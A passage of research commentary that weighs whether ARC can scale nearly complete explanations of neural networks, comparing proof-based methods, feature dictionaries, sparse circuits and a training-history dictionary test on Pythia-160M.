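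The methods with the strictest standards for an account have worked only on the smallest networks. Feature dictionaries work on a model with billions of weights but leave part of the variation unexplained. Gao and colleagues explain simple behaviors in detail, but have trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. ARC wants a nearly complete account of models much larger than any of these.

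I don't think this pattern is strong evidence against ARC's approach, because these methods have requirements that ARC drops. Certificates have to cover the worst case, and people have to be able to understand sparse circuits. Dropping these requirements could make a large difference, as dropping proofs did for the small transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. But nobody has shown that the compute needed for explanations would then grow no faster than the compute needed for training.

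There is even less evidence that watching a network train would help to explain it. The comparison on Pythia-160M comes closest to testing this, because only the shared dictionary could use the training history. It used fewer features at a time than the separate dictionaries and covered about as much of the variation.
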